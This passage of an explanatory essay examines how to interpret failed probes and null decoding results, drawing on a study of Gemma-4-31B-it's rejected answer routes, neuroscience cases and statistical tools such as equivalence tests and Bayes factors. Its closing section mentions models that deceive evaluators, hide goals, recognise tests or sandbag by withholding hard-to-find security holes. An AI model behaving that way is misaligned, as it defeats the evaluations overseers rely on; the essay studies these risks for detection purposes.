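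The looser condition complicates the null result, because the probe scored 0.703 there. Decoders that used the name vectors without the matching pre-answer activation scored at most 0.517, so the probe's score seems to depend on combining the two. However, Sion made this comparison afterwards and trained the simpler decoders on a mixture of conditions. When the relevant rules come before the names, the name vectors may therefore contain some information about the rejected continuation. In the strict condition, the recorded name vectors come too early to contain it, but the model could still have computed it at a later mention of the names without carrying it to the last token.

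The model may also have already chosen a path by that token. In Zur and colleagues' main example, steering the model towards another answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word that settled its answer, and almost never worked after that. Sion notes that an activation recorded before the output may still come after the model has internally committed to a choice. Sion's null result is compatible with the positive results of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, which came from activations across the whole prompt in networks trained specifically to find paths, where the unused path was a correct answer rather than a worse one.

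Sion's general principle is that a failed detection limits what a particular instrument could find in a particular set of cases, but doesn't by itself show that the variable is absent from the model. Sion adds that a sufficiently sensitive and well-powered null result must count against a specific hypothesis, because otherwise any claim about hidden representations could survive every failed test.

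### The final test that Sion didn't run

All of the matched-world results were exploratory, and the obvious next step was a preregistered test on about 600 new families. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy was about 52%, as in the larger run, the test's power would be about 0.35. Sion closed the study instead of running the test, because a null result would have been likely whether or not the effect was real, and preregistration would have made that result look more authoritative than it was.

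A larger test seems to have been feasible, though it was reasonable not to run one. By the usual approximation, 80% power would have required about three times as many families, or roughly 1,900. Sion's earlier test run recorded 4,800 worlds for US\$0.75 of cloud computing, so the extra recordings would probably have cost a few dollars. Such a test could have confirmed a very weak signal or put a tighter limit on it, but an accuracy of 52% might not be much evidence of how the model treats rejected routes.

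Had Sion stopped earlier, the study would have supported a false denial at some points and an unjustified discovery at others.

| Stopping point | What the step ruled out | What one could wrongly have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered test (0.020) | That this probe, with fixed name vectors, beats simple text features | The model doesn't encode the rejected route |
| New name vectors (0.69) | That the target can't be decoded from the activations at all | The model encodes the rejected route separately from the chosen one |
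| First matched worlds (0.479) | Almost nothing, because the positive control failed | The redesign confirms that the rejected route is absent |
| Larger run, looser condition only (0.703) | That the simpler decoders Sion tried can explain the score | The activation before the answer contains the rejected route by itself |
| Larger run, strict condition (0.521) | That this probe can read the rejected continuation from the last token with much more than 56% accuracy | The model encodes the rejected route nowhere |

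## What have failed searches in the brain shown?

Sion could not check whether the null result was correct, because nobody knows what Gemma-4-31B-it encodes about a rejected route. Neuroscientists who fail to decode a variable from a brain scan can sometimes check by recording single cells in the same region. If they find the variable there, the null result from the scan was a false negative.

### Thousands of cells in one number

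Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures one value per voxel every second or two. *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) estimates that a voxel 2 millimetres wide contains about 200,000 neurons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) cites only about 40,000 for a larger, 3-millimetre voxel in visual cortex. Even at the lower figure, a voxel contains far too many neurons for fMRI to tell them apart.

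Suppose that half of the neurons in a voxel respond more strongly to face A than to face B, by an amount d, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. If the two kinds are mixed at random, their preferences nearly cancel. For N neurons, the voxel's average response to the two faces typically differs by

difference ≈ d / √N.

With 25,000 neurons, roughly the number in a 1-millimetre voxel, the difference is 0.6% of d. If neighbouring neurons share a preference, in clusters of 2,500, the voxel contains only ten independent preferences and the difference rises to 32% of d. The neurons' preferences are equally clear in both cases, but clustering makes the signal 50 times as large, while the noise from the scanner and the blood vessels stays the same.

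Researchers can recover part of the loss with multivoxel pattern analysis, which decodes from many voxels at once. It usually trains a linear classifier on the voxels' responses, so it is a linear probe on voxels instead of activations. If noise is independent across voxels, an ideal combination of 235 voxels strengthens the signal by √235, or about 15 times. For the randomly mixed neurons, the resulting signal is still only about 10% of d.

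### Faces that the scanner could not tell apart

Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared imaging with single-cell recordings in the face patches of macaque monkeys, small regions rich in cells that respond mainly to faces. The thesis by Dubois describes an earlier version of the analysis in detail. It used 20 pictures, which showed four men from five angles between left and right profile. (Discover, reporting on the published paper, gives five men.)

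Dubois pooled single-cell data from three monkeys, with 68 neurons from the middle patches (ML and MF), 105 from AL, further forward, and 159 from AM, the furthest forward. A linear classifier was trained to identify the viewing angle or the man from each neuron's firing rate shortly after a picture appeared. Two other monkeys looked at the same pictures in a scanner with 1-millimetre voxels. A contrast agent in their blood roughly tripled the signal-to-noise ratio.

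| Patch | Angle, single cells | Angle, imaging | Identity, single cells | Identity, imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | Decoded | Decoded | Decoded, but least well | Not decoded, apart from one bright face in one monkey |
| AL | Decoded | Decoded | Decoded | Not decoded, apart from the same face |
| AM | Decoded | Decoded | Almost perfect | Not decoded |

For viewing angle, the classifier trained on voxels from AL tended to confuse left and right profiles, as neurons in AL do. The tables of right and wrong answers for the voxels and the neurons had a correlation of about 0.78 in both monkeys.

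Angle could be decoded from the scans of AL because the brain lays out the angle and identity of a face differently, so that success was little evidence that the method could detect identity. In other respects angle was a close positive control. It was decoded from the same patch and the same scans, with the same type of classifier, and identity had slightly more data, with about 25 blocks of scanning per man against 20 per angle. Someone with only the scans would therefore have had a strong case that AL encodes the angle of a face but not whose face it is.

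Dubois tested several explanations for the difference. Poor signal in the forward patches couldn't explain it, because signal quality in one monkey's AM was about the same as in regions of the other monkey where the classifier could read the angle. Sparse coding, in which few cells respond to any one face, didn't explain it either, because the code for identity in AL was no sparser than the code for angle. Dubois then compared neurons recorded within a millimetre of each other. In AL, neighbours had similar preferences for angle but no detectable similarity in their preferences for identity, and a signal arranged this way averages out across neurons.

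The clustering explanation fits AL better than AM. In AM, neighbouring cells showed weak similarity for both variables, yet only the angle could be decoded from the scans. The single-cell and imaging data also came from different monkeys, although Dubois could decode identity from 28 AM cells in one of the scanned animals, but less accurately. With only about 100 independent blocks per monkey and a chance level of 25%, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of about 36%, so the voxels could also have carried a weak identity signal.

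Dubois found even less with a second imaging method, which relies on neurons responding less to a repeated stimulus. If a region encodes identity, it should respond more strongly to a series of different faces than to one face shown repeatedly. Dubois found no consistent effect of this kind for identity or angle. Since the region certainly encodes angle, the method failed its positive control, and Dubois attributed the null results to low power rather than to the absence of either variable.

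However, *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that imaging could decode identity from a face region of the human brain. De-Wit and colleagues add that imaging may also miss information carried by the precise timing of neural activity, even when similar cells cluster together.

The layout of cells can even make decoding scores rank regions in the wrong order. Most cells in the visual region MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet imaging decodes motion better from V1, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) note in *Decoding the Brain*. They point to a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which a classifier can exploit and which MT+ seems to lack. A researcher who judged each region's role in processing motion by its decoding score would therefore underrate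 MT+.

### Three readings of failed decoding

Most imaging studies have no cell recordings to show why a classifier failed to distinguish two conditions from a region's activity. *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use* (Gallivan, McLean and colleagues, 2013) lists three possible explanations. The region may not be involved in either condition, its activity patterns may differ between the conditions in a way the classifier can't detect, or it may be equally involved in both without distinguishing them.

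In one study, 13 volunteers prepared either to grasp a block or just to touch it, using a hand or a pair of reverse tongs, which open when the hand closes. A classifier was used to predict the action from brain activity just before the movement. In some regions it worked only for the hand, and in others only for the tongs. Even where it worked, it was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

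Gallivan and colleagues addressed the first possibility by choosing most of their regions because they were active while people planned and made the movements. They admit that the second is hard to exclude, but point out that the classifier failed where it should have, for example in the somatosensory cortex (which processes touch) before the hand had touched anything. This null control does not test sensitivity, since a classifier too weak to find anything would also have failed there. The classifier's success in the same region once the movement began is more useful, because it shows that the method could read that region when the signal was strong.

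Decoding the hand but not the tongs from the same region also doesn't establish that the hand is easier to decode there, because one score may fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. When the team compared the scores directly, the hand was significantly easier to decode in one of the two "hand" regions. In the other, which responds to images of bodies and for which they had only eight participants, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.106). Some researchers also report a Bayes factor with a null result, as Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2022) did in *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, but readers can't determine from it which of the three possibilities caused the failure.

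*Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* (Lee and Baker, 2016) reviews the search for the brain regions that hold an image in mind over a few seconds. Many studies decoded the remembered item from visual cortex but not from frontal or parietal cortex, which suggested that only visual regions stored it.

Lee, Baker and a colleague asked people to remember an object for one of two purposes. In some trials, people had to decide whether a fragment belonged to the object, so they needed to remember its visual details. In others, they had to decide whether a new object was of the same kind, so remembering the name was enough. In the fragment task, the researchers could decode the object from visual regions but not from prefrontal cortex. In the naming task, the reverse was true. The objects were the same in both tasks, and average activity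 in the two regions didn't depend on the task. Either task alone would have produced a misleading null result for one region.

### Memories that vanish and return

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds, is unusually useful for studying null results. If a person can later recall an item, their brain must have stored it somehow, so a failure to decode the item can't mean it was gone.

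In a typical experiment, people memorise two items, then see a cue showing which one they will need first. LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle (2014), in *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?*, describe behavioural evidence that the other item leaves the focus of attention without being lost. In one study, a second cue sometimes redirected people to the item the first cue had not indicated, and they remembered it about as accurately as if they had received only one cue. LaRocque and colleagues caution that the cues came only 0.6 seconds apart, perhaps too soon for attention to have left the item.

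In brain imaging and scalp recordings, items held in memory but not attended to seemed to disappear. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues reported in 2012 that a classifier could identify the attended item from fMRI, while evidence for the unattended item fell to baseline. When a later cue made that item relevant, evidence for it returned. This suggested that the brain can store a memory without sustained firing, perhaps through temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons. If so, the memory would not be detectable in brain activity until a new signal passed through the altered connections.

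Rose and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of latent working memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, tried to send such a signal by applying a brief magnetic pulse to the brain through the skull while people held two items in mind. The unattended item had become undecodable from the electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), and the pulse made it decodable again for a short time. The pulse had this effect only while people might still need the item, and not after a second cue had ruled it out.

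In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) showed people a bright flash, irrelevant to the task, while they remembered the orientations of striped patterns. The EEG response to the flash depended on the orientation they were holding in memory. In an experiment where people needed both patterns, one after the other, the response also depended on the orientation of the unattended pattern. Since neither the flash nor the magnetic pulse carried information about the memory, whatever made the response specific to it must already have been in the brain.

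But a specific response doesn't require silent storage. Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Restoration of fMRI Decodability Does Not Imply Latent Working Memory States*, showed that a model with only continuous activity could reproduce a related imaging result, in which a cue made a memory easier to decode again after it had become hard to decode. In the model, activity for the unattended item becomes too weak to detect through the measurement noise, and the cue strengthens it again. A classifier would perform at chance whether the activity was this weak or completely absent.

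In *Cortical specialization for attended versus unattended working memory*, Christophel and colleagues (2018) decoded unattended items from parietal cortex and from a frontal region involved in eye movements, but not from the visual regions that carried attended items. On this account, earlier searches had looked mainly in the wrong regions.

The most direct challenge came from a re-analysis of the flash experiments. In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) concluded that the original analysis had failed to decode unattended items from the supposedly silent period before the flash because it lacked statistical power. They could decode the items from that period with a more powerful analysis, or by using the strength of alpha waves (slow rhythms at about 10 cycles per second)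 instead of the raw voltage.

This result weakens the flash experiments as evidence that the brain can store memories without ongoing activity, but it doesn't show that all storage depends on activity. Alpha waves may reflect where a person directs attention, and a brain could use both mechanisms. Recordings from single cells support a mixture. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello and colleagues (2024) recorded large groups of neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Information about the remembered item switched on and off within single trials, and during the "off" periods the cells' firing returned to its spontaneous rate. Coordination between the cells still carried information about the item, which the researchers take as a sign of storage in the connections between neurons.

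As of 2026, the dispute remains open. The human experiments show that the right disturbance can reveal a memory that a standard decoder misses. They don't show that the neurons were silent beforehand, because scalp recordings and scans can only put an upper limit on activity.

### When drift imitates a signal

Stricter analysis can also turn a discovery into a null result, and it may then be unclear which result was wrong. One long-running case concerns the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. Many studies had reported neurons there whose firing varies with an action's value, which is the reward the animal expects from an action such as choosing the left lever.

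*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) argued that slow drift in firing rates could have produced these findings. An animal learns gradually, so the value of an action changes slowly over many trials. A neuron's firing rate also drifts, for reasons that may be unrelated to reward. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together by chance, but the standard analysis treated each trial as independent.

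The effect can be very large. Suppose that value and firing rate are unrelated, but that each has a correlation of 0.9 between one trial and the next. Then

effective number of trials = actual number × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²),

so 200 trials are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. A test that assumes 200 and allows 5% false positives will in fact give them about half the time.

As a null control, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard analysis to recordings from unrelated experiments, including some from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The analysis falsely identified action-value neurons there too. Separately, they objected that many experiments could not distinguish the value of an action from related quantities, such as the animal's overall tendency to choose it. They applied a stricter test to neurons from the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes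 the striatum) that had passed the standard one, and did not detect action values.

That failure needs the same scrutiny as any other null result, because with 21 effective trials a valid test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.6 or larger. With 200 independent trials, a correlation of 0.2 would be enough. Some corrections make detection even less likely. One compares how well a neuron's activity fits the values in its own session with how well it fits values from other sessions. If value rises and falls at similar times in every session, a neuron that does encode value will fit the other sessions well too, and the comparison will reject it.

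Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, used several tests based on shuffled and artificial data to re-examine whether neurons represent action values. Drift could not fully explain the value signals in recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. The researchers also found that neurons mix information about value with information about other aspects of the decision. The earlier studies probably overestimated how common value signals were, but the conclusion that there was no good evidence for them now looks too strong.

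Experimenters can reduce this problem by changing the values often and in an order that differs randomly between sessions. Drift is then less likely to match the values, and the stricter test loses less power.

### A search across the whole brain

Until recently, researchers usually recorded from only one or a few brain regions at a time, and chose regions where they expected to find something. A variable encoded in many regions can then appear to be encoded only in the few that have been examined. For example, earlier studies of how animals use expectations found signals in regions involved in decisions, while evidence from early sensory regions was mixed.

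The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, trained mice on the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The pattern appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and 20% of the time in others, and the mouse got no cue when the block changed. A mouse that kept track of recent trials could therefore guess the side more accurately when the pattern was faint.

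*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) describes the collaboration's main recordings, which came from 139 mice and 699 probes (here, thin electrode arrays). They covered 279 brain areas and 621,733 units, of which 75,708 met the criteria for well-isolated single neurons. The companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), tested which regions encode the mouse's expectation about the side.

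Expectation changes slowly over a session, so drift could easily have produced false detections. The team therefore compared each result with decoding scores for artificial sessions, in which the blocks followed the same rules but had no connection to the recorded activity. Even with this control, they could decode the expectation from at least 20–30% of regions, including the first stages of visual processing and regions that control movement.

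The smaller studies may have been right about the regions they examined. A team that records only from parietal cortex, for example, can correctly report finding expectations there. The mistake is to conclude that a region lacks the variable when no one has recorded from it, or when too few of its cells have been recorded. The same caution applies to the 70–80% of regions where the new study detected nothing, because it had an average of about 270 well-isolated neurons per area, spread over several mice, and far fewer in some areas. The 20–30% of regions where it did detect the variable is therefore a minimum.

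### What carries over to artificial networks

A probe on activations avoids the averaging that hid faces from the scanner, because a researcher can read every unit of an artificial network separately. A linear probe can also give neighbouring units opposite weights, so their arrangement doesn't matter. The problem returns when researchers average the activations before probing. Suppose one token in 500 carries a variable and the researcher probes the average activation over all 500. The signal shrinks 500-fold but independent noise shrinks only by √500, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a factor of about 22.

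Complete recording also removes the problem of unrecorded neurons. Even the brain-wide recordings sampled less than 1% of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain.

Brains and networks also differ in their sources of noise. Neuroscientists show the same picture many times because the brain's response varies. Repeating a prompt in a fixed network adds no information because the response is the same each time. Variation between prompts acts as noise for a probe, so a study of a network needs different inputs instead.

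Drift is not a concern when a researcher runs separate prompts through a fixed model, but it is when the data come from successive tokens of a long document, steps of an agent's work or copies of a model saved during training. For example, a probe for an agent's growing "suspicion" could succeed just by detecting how far the conversation has progressed. Comparing the probe's output with suspicion scores from other conversations of similar length would reveal this, but would reduce statistical power, as it did in the striatum.

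Viewing angle was a poor positive control for identity in the face patches, much as empty squares are a poor positive control for disc colour when probing a neural network for the state of an Othello board. In both cases, a method that detects the first property may still miss the second.

Language models also have something like a silent memory. A transformer keeps the results of its computations at earlier tokens and can retrieve them later through attention. A probe at the latest token may therefore fail to detect a name from the start of a conversation until a question calls for it. Unlike a neuroscientist, the researcher can look for the name directly at the earlier tokens. Adding a question and probing again is the nearest equivalent of the magnetic pulse, but the pulse contained no information about the memory, whereas a question may prompt the model to work out an answer it had not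 computed before. To tell whether the answer was stored or newly computed, the researcher has to check whether activations from before the question already contained it.

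## What may be concluded from a null result?

A null result makes it less likely that the variable is present, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the null result = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate).

The odds are the probability that the variable is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The fraction is the probability of a null result if the variable is present (1 − power) divided by the probability of a null result if it is absent (1 − false-positive rate).

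Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the variable is present and accepts a 5% false positive rate. Sion estimates a power of 0.35 for the final test on unchosen paths. At that power, a null result lowers the odds to 0.65/0.95, which leaves a 41% probability that the variable is present. At a power of 0.95, the probability is 5%. The table also covers two other starting probabilities.

| Probability of presence before the study | After a null result, power 0.35 | Power 0.80 | Power 0.95 |
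|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 65% | 32% |

The bottom row matters for language models because a model often does well at a task that seems to need the variable. According to Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explaining a system's success by saying that it represents a property implies that the system would have failed without that representation. If a probe finds nothing in a model that succeeds, either the probe missed the property or the model can do the task without representing it. Someone who strongly doubts that the model could do the task that way should still think the property is fairly likely to be present, even after a good study finds nothing.

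### Power has to cover the whole procedure

The power in this formula is usually lower than the one in a sample-size calculation, which assumes that the probe can read the variable at all. Suppose a linear probe detects a linearly encoded variable 95% of the time, but the researcher sees a 40% chance that the variable, if present, has a form the probe can't read, like disc colour in Othello. In that case the probe reports a detection only by accident, 5% of the time. The overall power is then

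0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59,

and from even odds a null result leaves a 30% probability of presence instead of 5%. More data would hardly help. Even if the probe never missed a linear code, the probability would fall only to 29%. A second probe that can read other forms would do much more.

The 40% is a judgement, and so is any estimate of the chance that the researcher recorded from the wrong layer or token. Power also depends on the signal's strength, so it should be averaged over the strengths the researcher considers plausible. These judgements are uncomfortable to make, but leaving them out amounts to setting the risks to zero.

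### Showing that an effect is small

An ordinary test checks whether a score differs from chance, and a small enough study will never detect a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models (2026)*, which is about whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, therefore states in advance that failing to find a difference will not count as evidence of equivalence.

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the true effect is large enough to matter and tries to reject it. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against effects above the margin and one against effects below its negative. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that, for its version of the method, both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly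 when the 90% confidence interval lies between these two limits.

For example, a probe for a balanced yes-or-no variable gets 51% of 2,000 independent test examples right, and the researcher has set an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points around chance. The standard error is 1.1 points, so the 90% interval runs from 49.2% to 52.8%. This is within the 47% to 53% range, so the result establishes equivalence to chance within 3 points. With 400 examples, the same score has an interval from 46.9% to 55.1%, which is too wide to show whether the probe beats chance. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 3 points when the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a study needs about 2,400 examples.

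The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which should be chosen independently of the data under test. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a preprint that tests whether nonlinear and linear probes are equivalent across ten models, uses a margin of 0.03 in its correlation measure, twice its tolerance for treating the scores of its best layers as flat. In the introspection study, Ferrara avoided choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data supported, which lets readers decide whether an effect of that size would matter. Ferrara points out that with more than 11,000 pairs, an ordinary test would flag effects far too small to be of interest.

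An equivalence test on probe accuracy can show that a probe performs close to chance, but the activations may still encode the variable. In the idealised Othello example, a linear probe for colour has a true accuracy of 50%. A million test positions would show that its accuracy is within a fraction of a percentage point of chance, even though the activations determine the colour of every disc.

### Bayes factors

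A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed score is under two hypotheses. It therefore uses the score itself, whereas the formula at the start of this section uses only the fact that the score missed a threshold.

In the smaller study, the probe got 204 of 400 examples right. If its true accuracy is 50%, the probability of exactly 204 correct answers is 3.7%. Calculating the same probability under the alternative hypothesis requires specifying how likely each accuracy is. If every accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely, the probability is 0.33%. The Bayes factor is therefore 3.7/0.33, or about 11 in favour of chance. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the study, the probability that the probe can read the variable is now 8%.

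If the alternative hypothesis covers only accuracies from 50% to 60%, the probability of 204 correct answers rises to 1.6%. The Bayes factor in favor of the null falls to 2.3, and a prior probability of 50% for the alternative falls to 31%. The Bayes factor was larger with the wide alternative because most of that alternative's probability was on accuracies such as 80%, which the score rules out. The data are therefore good evidence against an easily readable variable but poor evidence against a faint one, and a Bayes factor can't be interpreted unless its alternative hypothesis is also reported.

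Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, used Bayes factors to argue for the null hypothesis. They asked whether the brain represents the number zero in the same way as the absence of something a person was looking for. In one task, 29 people judged whether they had seen a faint striped patch in visual noise. In two others, they compared the averages of numbers from zero to five, shown as numerals or as dots. The researchers recorded neural activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures its magnetic fields from outside the head. They trained classifiers to tell "absent" from "present" reports and tested them on zero versus other numbers, and they also did the reverse.

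In Barnett and Fleming's study, classifiers for zero transferred between numerals and dots, with average Bayes factors of about 12 and 5 in favour of a shared code. The average Bayes factors for transfer between the number zero and seeing nothing favoured chance, by factors of roughly 145 to 2,750. The study had good positive controls. Each kind of absence was decodable within its own task, and a classifier for stimulus colour transferred between every pair of tasks, so the differences between tasks had not made transfer impossible. In one brief exception, at about 0.3 seconds, the evidence favoured a shared code between empty dot displays and unseen patches, which Barnett and Fleming attribute to visual features shared by the two kinds of display.

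These Bayes factors are very large for 29 people, partly because of how the alternative hypothesis was defined. Classifiers often score slightly above chance on brain recordings even when there is nothing to decode, so Barnett and Fleming included only effect sizes of at least 0.5 in the alternative, meaning an average advantage over chance of at least half the standard deviation between participants. Weaker effects could then count in favour of the null. Not all of these are negligible, since an ordinary one-sided test with 29 people would detect an effect of 0.5 more than 80% of the time. The data favour the absence of a shared code that MEG can detect with at least moderate consistency across people. They can't rule out overlap among single cells, which scans of the face patches also failed to reveal.

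### Can failed probes ever be evidence of absence?

Three positions on this question have been published, and Sion's objection that a claim must be able to fail a test helps to compare them. The rules of probability support the objection. The probability of a claim before a study is the average of its probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a detection would raise the claim's probability, a null result must lower it. The only exception is a test whose power equals its false-positive rate, since neither result of such a test is evidence about the claim.

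*Representation in large language models* goes furthest in inferring absence from null results. In it, the philosopher Cameron Yetman compares a simple probe to a child following the clues of a scavenger hunt. An adult can follow any clues the child can, but may also succeed where the child gets stuck, so one failed probe is poor evidence of absence. If many different probes all fail, however, Yetman regards this as "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information isn't there. Yetman also argues that a null result is in one respect less ambiguous than a positive one. A successful probe may have detected some other property that merely accompanies the one of interest, whereas a failed probe counts against the presence of both.

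This position answers the objection, but the strength of the evidence depends on how different the probes are. If five probes each have the overall power of 0.59 calculated above and fail for unrelated reasons, five null results reduce the probability that the network represents the variable from 50% to 1.5%. If all five are linear, they miss the same kinds of representation, and the probability stays at about 29% however many more linear probes the researcher adds. Yetman also infers that after such failures the network is probably using something like a look-up table. This inference is weaker, because the network may do the task using a different variable. For example, a network can predict orbits by fitting ellipses, without computing forces.

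Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, take the opposite view. Their probe, given a single word's vector from the language model BERT, correctly named the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51% of the time, choosing among 8,282 words. A probe for grammar might therefore be working out the grammar from the neighbouring words. They reviewed the baselines that were meant to exclude this, including random labels, word vectors without context and untrained networks, and concluded that none can establish whether linguistic structure is present or absent. They doubt that a suitable baseline can exist until researchers fully understand the model.

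Most of this argument concerns positive results. A probe's ability to learn grammar from neighbouring words explains a high score, but it makes a low score harder to explain away, because the probe failed even with this extra source of information. Their experiments with small samples are more relevant to null results. When the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's context-free word vectors outperformed its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, but the sixth layer did better with more. In ELMo, repeating each word vector, which adds no information, was enough to make the word vectors outperform the first trained layer with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, that layer did better, by 86% to 73%. A researcher with a small sample could have wrongly concluded that the trained layers contribute nothing.

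Kunz and Kuhlmann avoid the objection by making a different claim. In their view, probes measure how easily a classifier learns a task from given activations, and a null result can refute a statement such as "grammatical relations are easier to learn from layer 6 than from the word vectors, given 500 examples". Their requirement of full understanding is too strict for claims about whether a variable is present. Researchers can plant a signal or compile a network so that they know a variable is there, then measure how often a probe misses it, without understanding everything else in the model.

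The third position concerns whether a network uses a variable. In the single-author preprint *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told language models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This hint raised the rate at which three models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the hint. Linear directions recovered the hinted option with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Removing those directions had little effect, and where the effect was largest, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it.

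Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, such a failure supports only the conclusion that the claim is "not established", because the hint could act through another direction, a nonlinear code or components that the experiment didn't touch. This is a sensible rule about what to assert, and people can still lower their estimate of how likely the claim is. But if "not established" is the whole conclusion, the objection applies, because a defender of the claim can always propose another pathway.

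The preprint's results support a more definite conclusion. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the direction at the chosen layer and token shifted the prediction of the explanation's first word by between −0.3% and +0.3% of the shift that changing the hint produces. Unless other components compensated for the removal, this refutes the specific hypothesis that the explanation depends substantially on that direction at that layer and token, but it doesn't refute the broader claim.

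### A low score and a missing ability

Even a correct null result about activations may reveal little about what the model can do. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probe results with model performance across 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct the grammatical links in sentences, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

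None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted the models' results on BLiMP as a whole (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Among 13 grammatical phenomena, the scores significantly predicted results only on agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this exception because a control probe trained on a task without grammar also predicted results on one of the 13. They also checked whether the probe found the link that the choice depended on in individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe succeeded and the model failed, or the reverse, in 40–60% of cases.

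A model may therefore have an ability despite a low probe score, or lack it despite a high one. In Yetman's analogy, a driver may reach a school without a map by always turning right, or fail to reach it despite having a perfect map because roadworks block the way.

However, Agarwal and colleagues' main finding is itself a null result, and their conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" performance is too strong. With 32 models, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.48 or larger. For the first probe, the published figures imply a correlation of 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. Even for the probe with no visible relation, the interval extends to about 0.35. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases. The data rule out a close relation between probe scores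 and grammatical performance across models, but not a moderate one. The sentence-level mismatches better support the practical warning.

### What a study may say

The wording of a conclusion should match the checks made in the study. The statements below run from weakest to strongest, and each requires its own checks as well as those for the statements above it.

| Permissible statement | What the study needs | Example |
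|---|---|---|
| This probe did not detect the variable. | A criterion fixed in advance | Sion's preregistered test, whose probe also missed a state named in the prompt |
| This probe did not detect the variable, but it did detect a known signal. | A positive control at the same site | Scans of a monkey's face patch that revealed the angle of a face but not whose it was |
| This probe's accuracy lies below a stated bound. | An equivalence test or upper confidence limit, based on independent examples | Sion's larger run, with a bound of about 56% in the strict condition |
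| The variable is absent above this size, in this form, at this site. | Planted signals of that form and size that the full procedure reliably detects | Truong's measures of training state, which contain no linear signal as strong as the planted one |

The face-patch example shows why the second statement is still weak, since single cells in that patch did encode identity. The fourth can cover several forms, layers and token positions if the study has a control for each. In that statement, "absent" always means absent at the stated size and in the stated form. Without those limits, the claim would usually be false, because an unlimited probe could read almost anything in the input from the activations.

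None of these statements covers use, which requires an intervention, or ability, which requires a test of the model's behaviour.

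## Which methods reduce false negatives in evaluations of AI models?

Developers and outside auditors test AI models partly to find out whether they deceive people, recognise when they are being tested or hide what they can do. A null result in such a test is good news, so people have less incentive to question it than one about tense or grammar.

If a probe fails to detect deception, evaluators may believe a model that falsely denies having a hidden goal. If a probe fails to detect that a model knows it is being tested, they may take its good behaviour as evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer could then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*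 (2026) also considers a model that holds back on safety work, for example by not reporting the security holes that are hardest to find.

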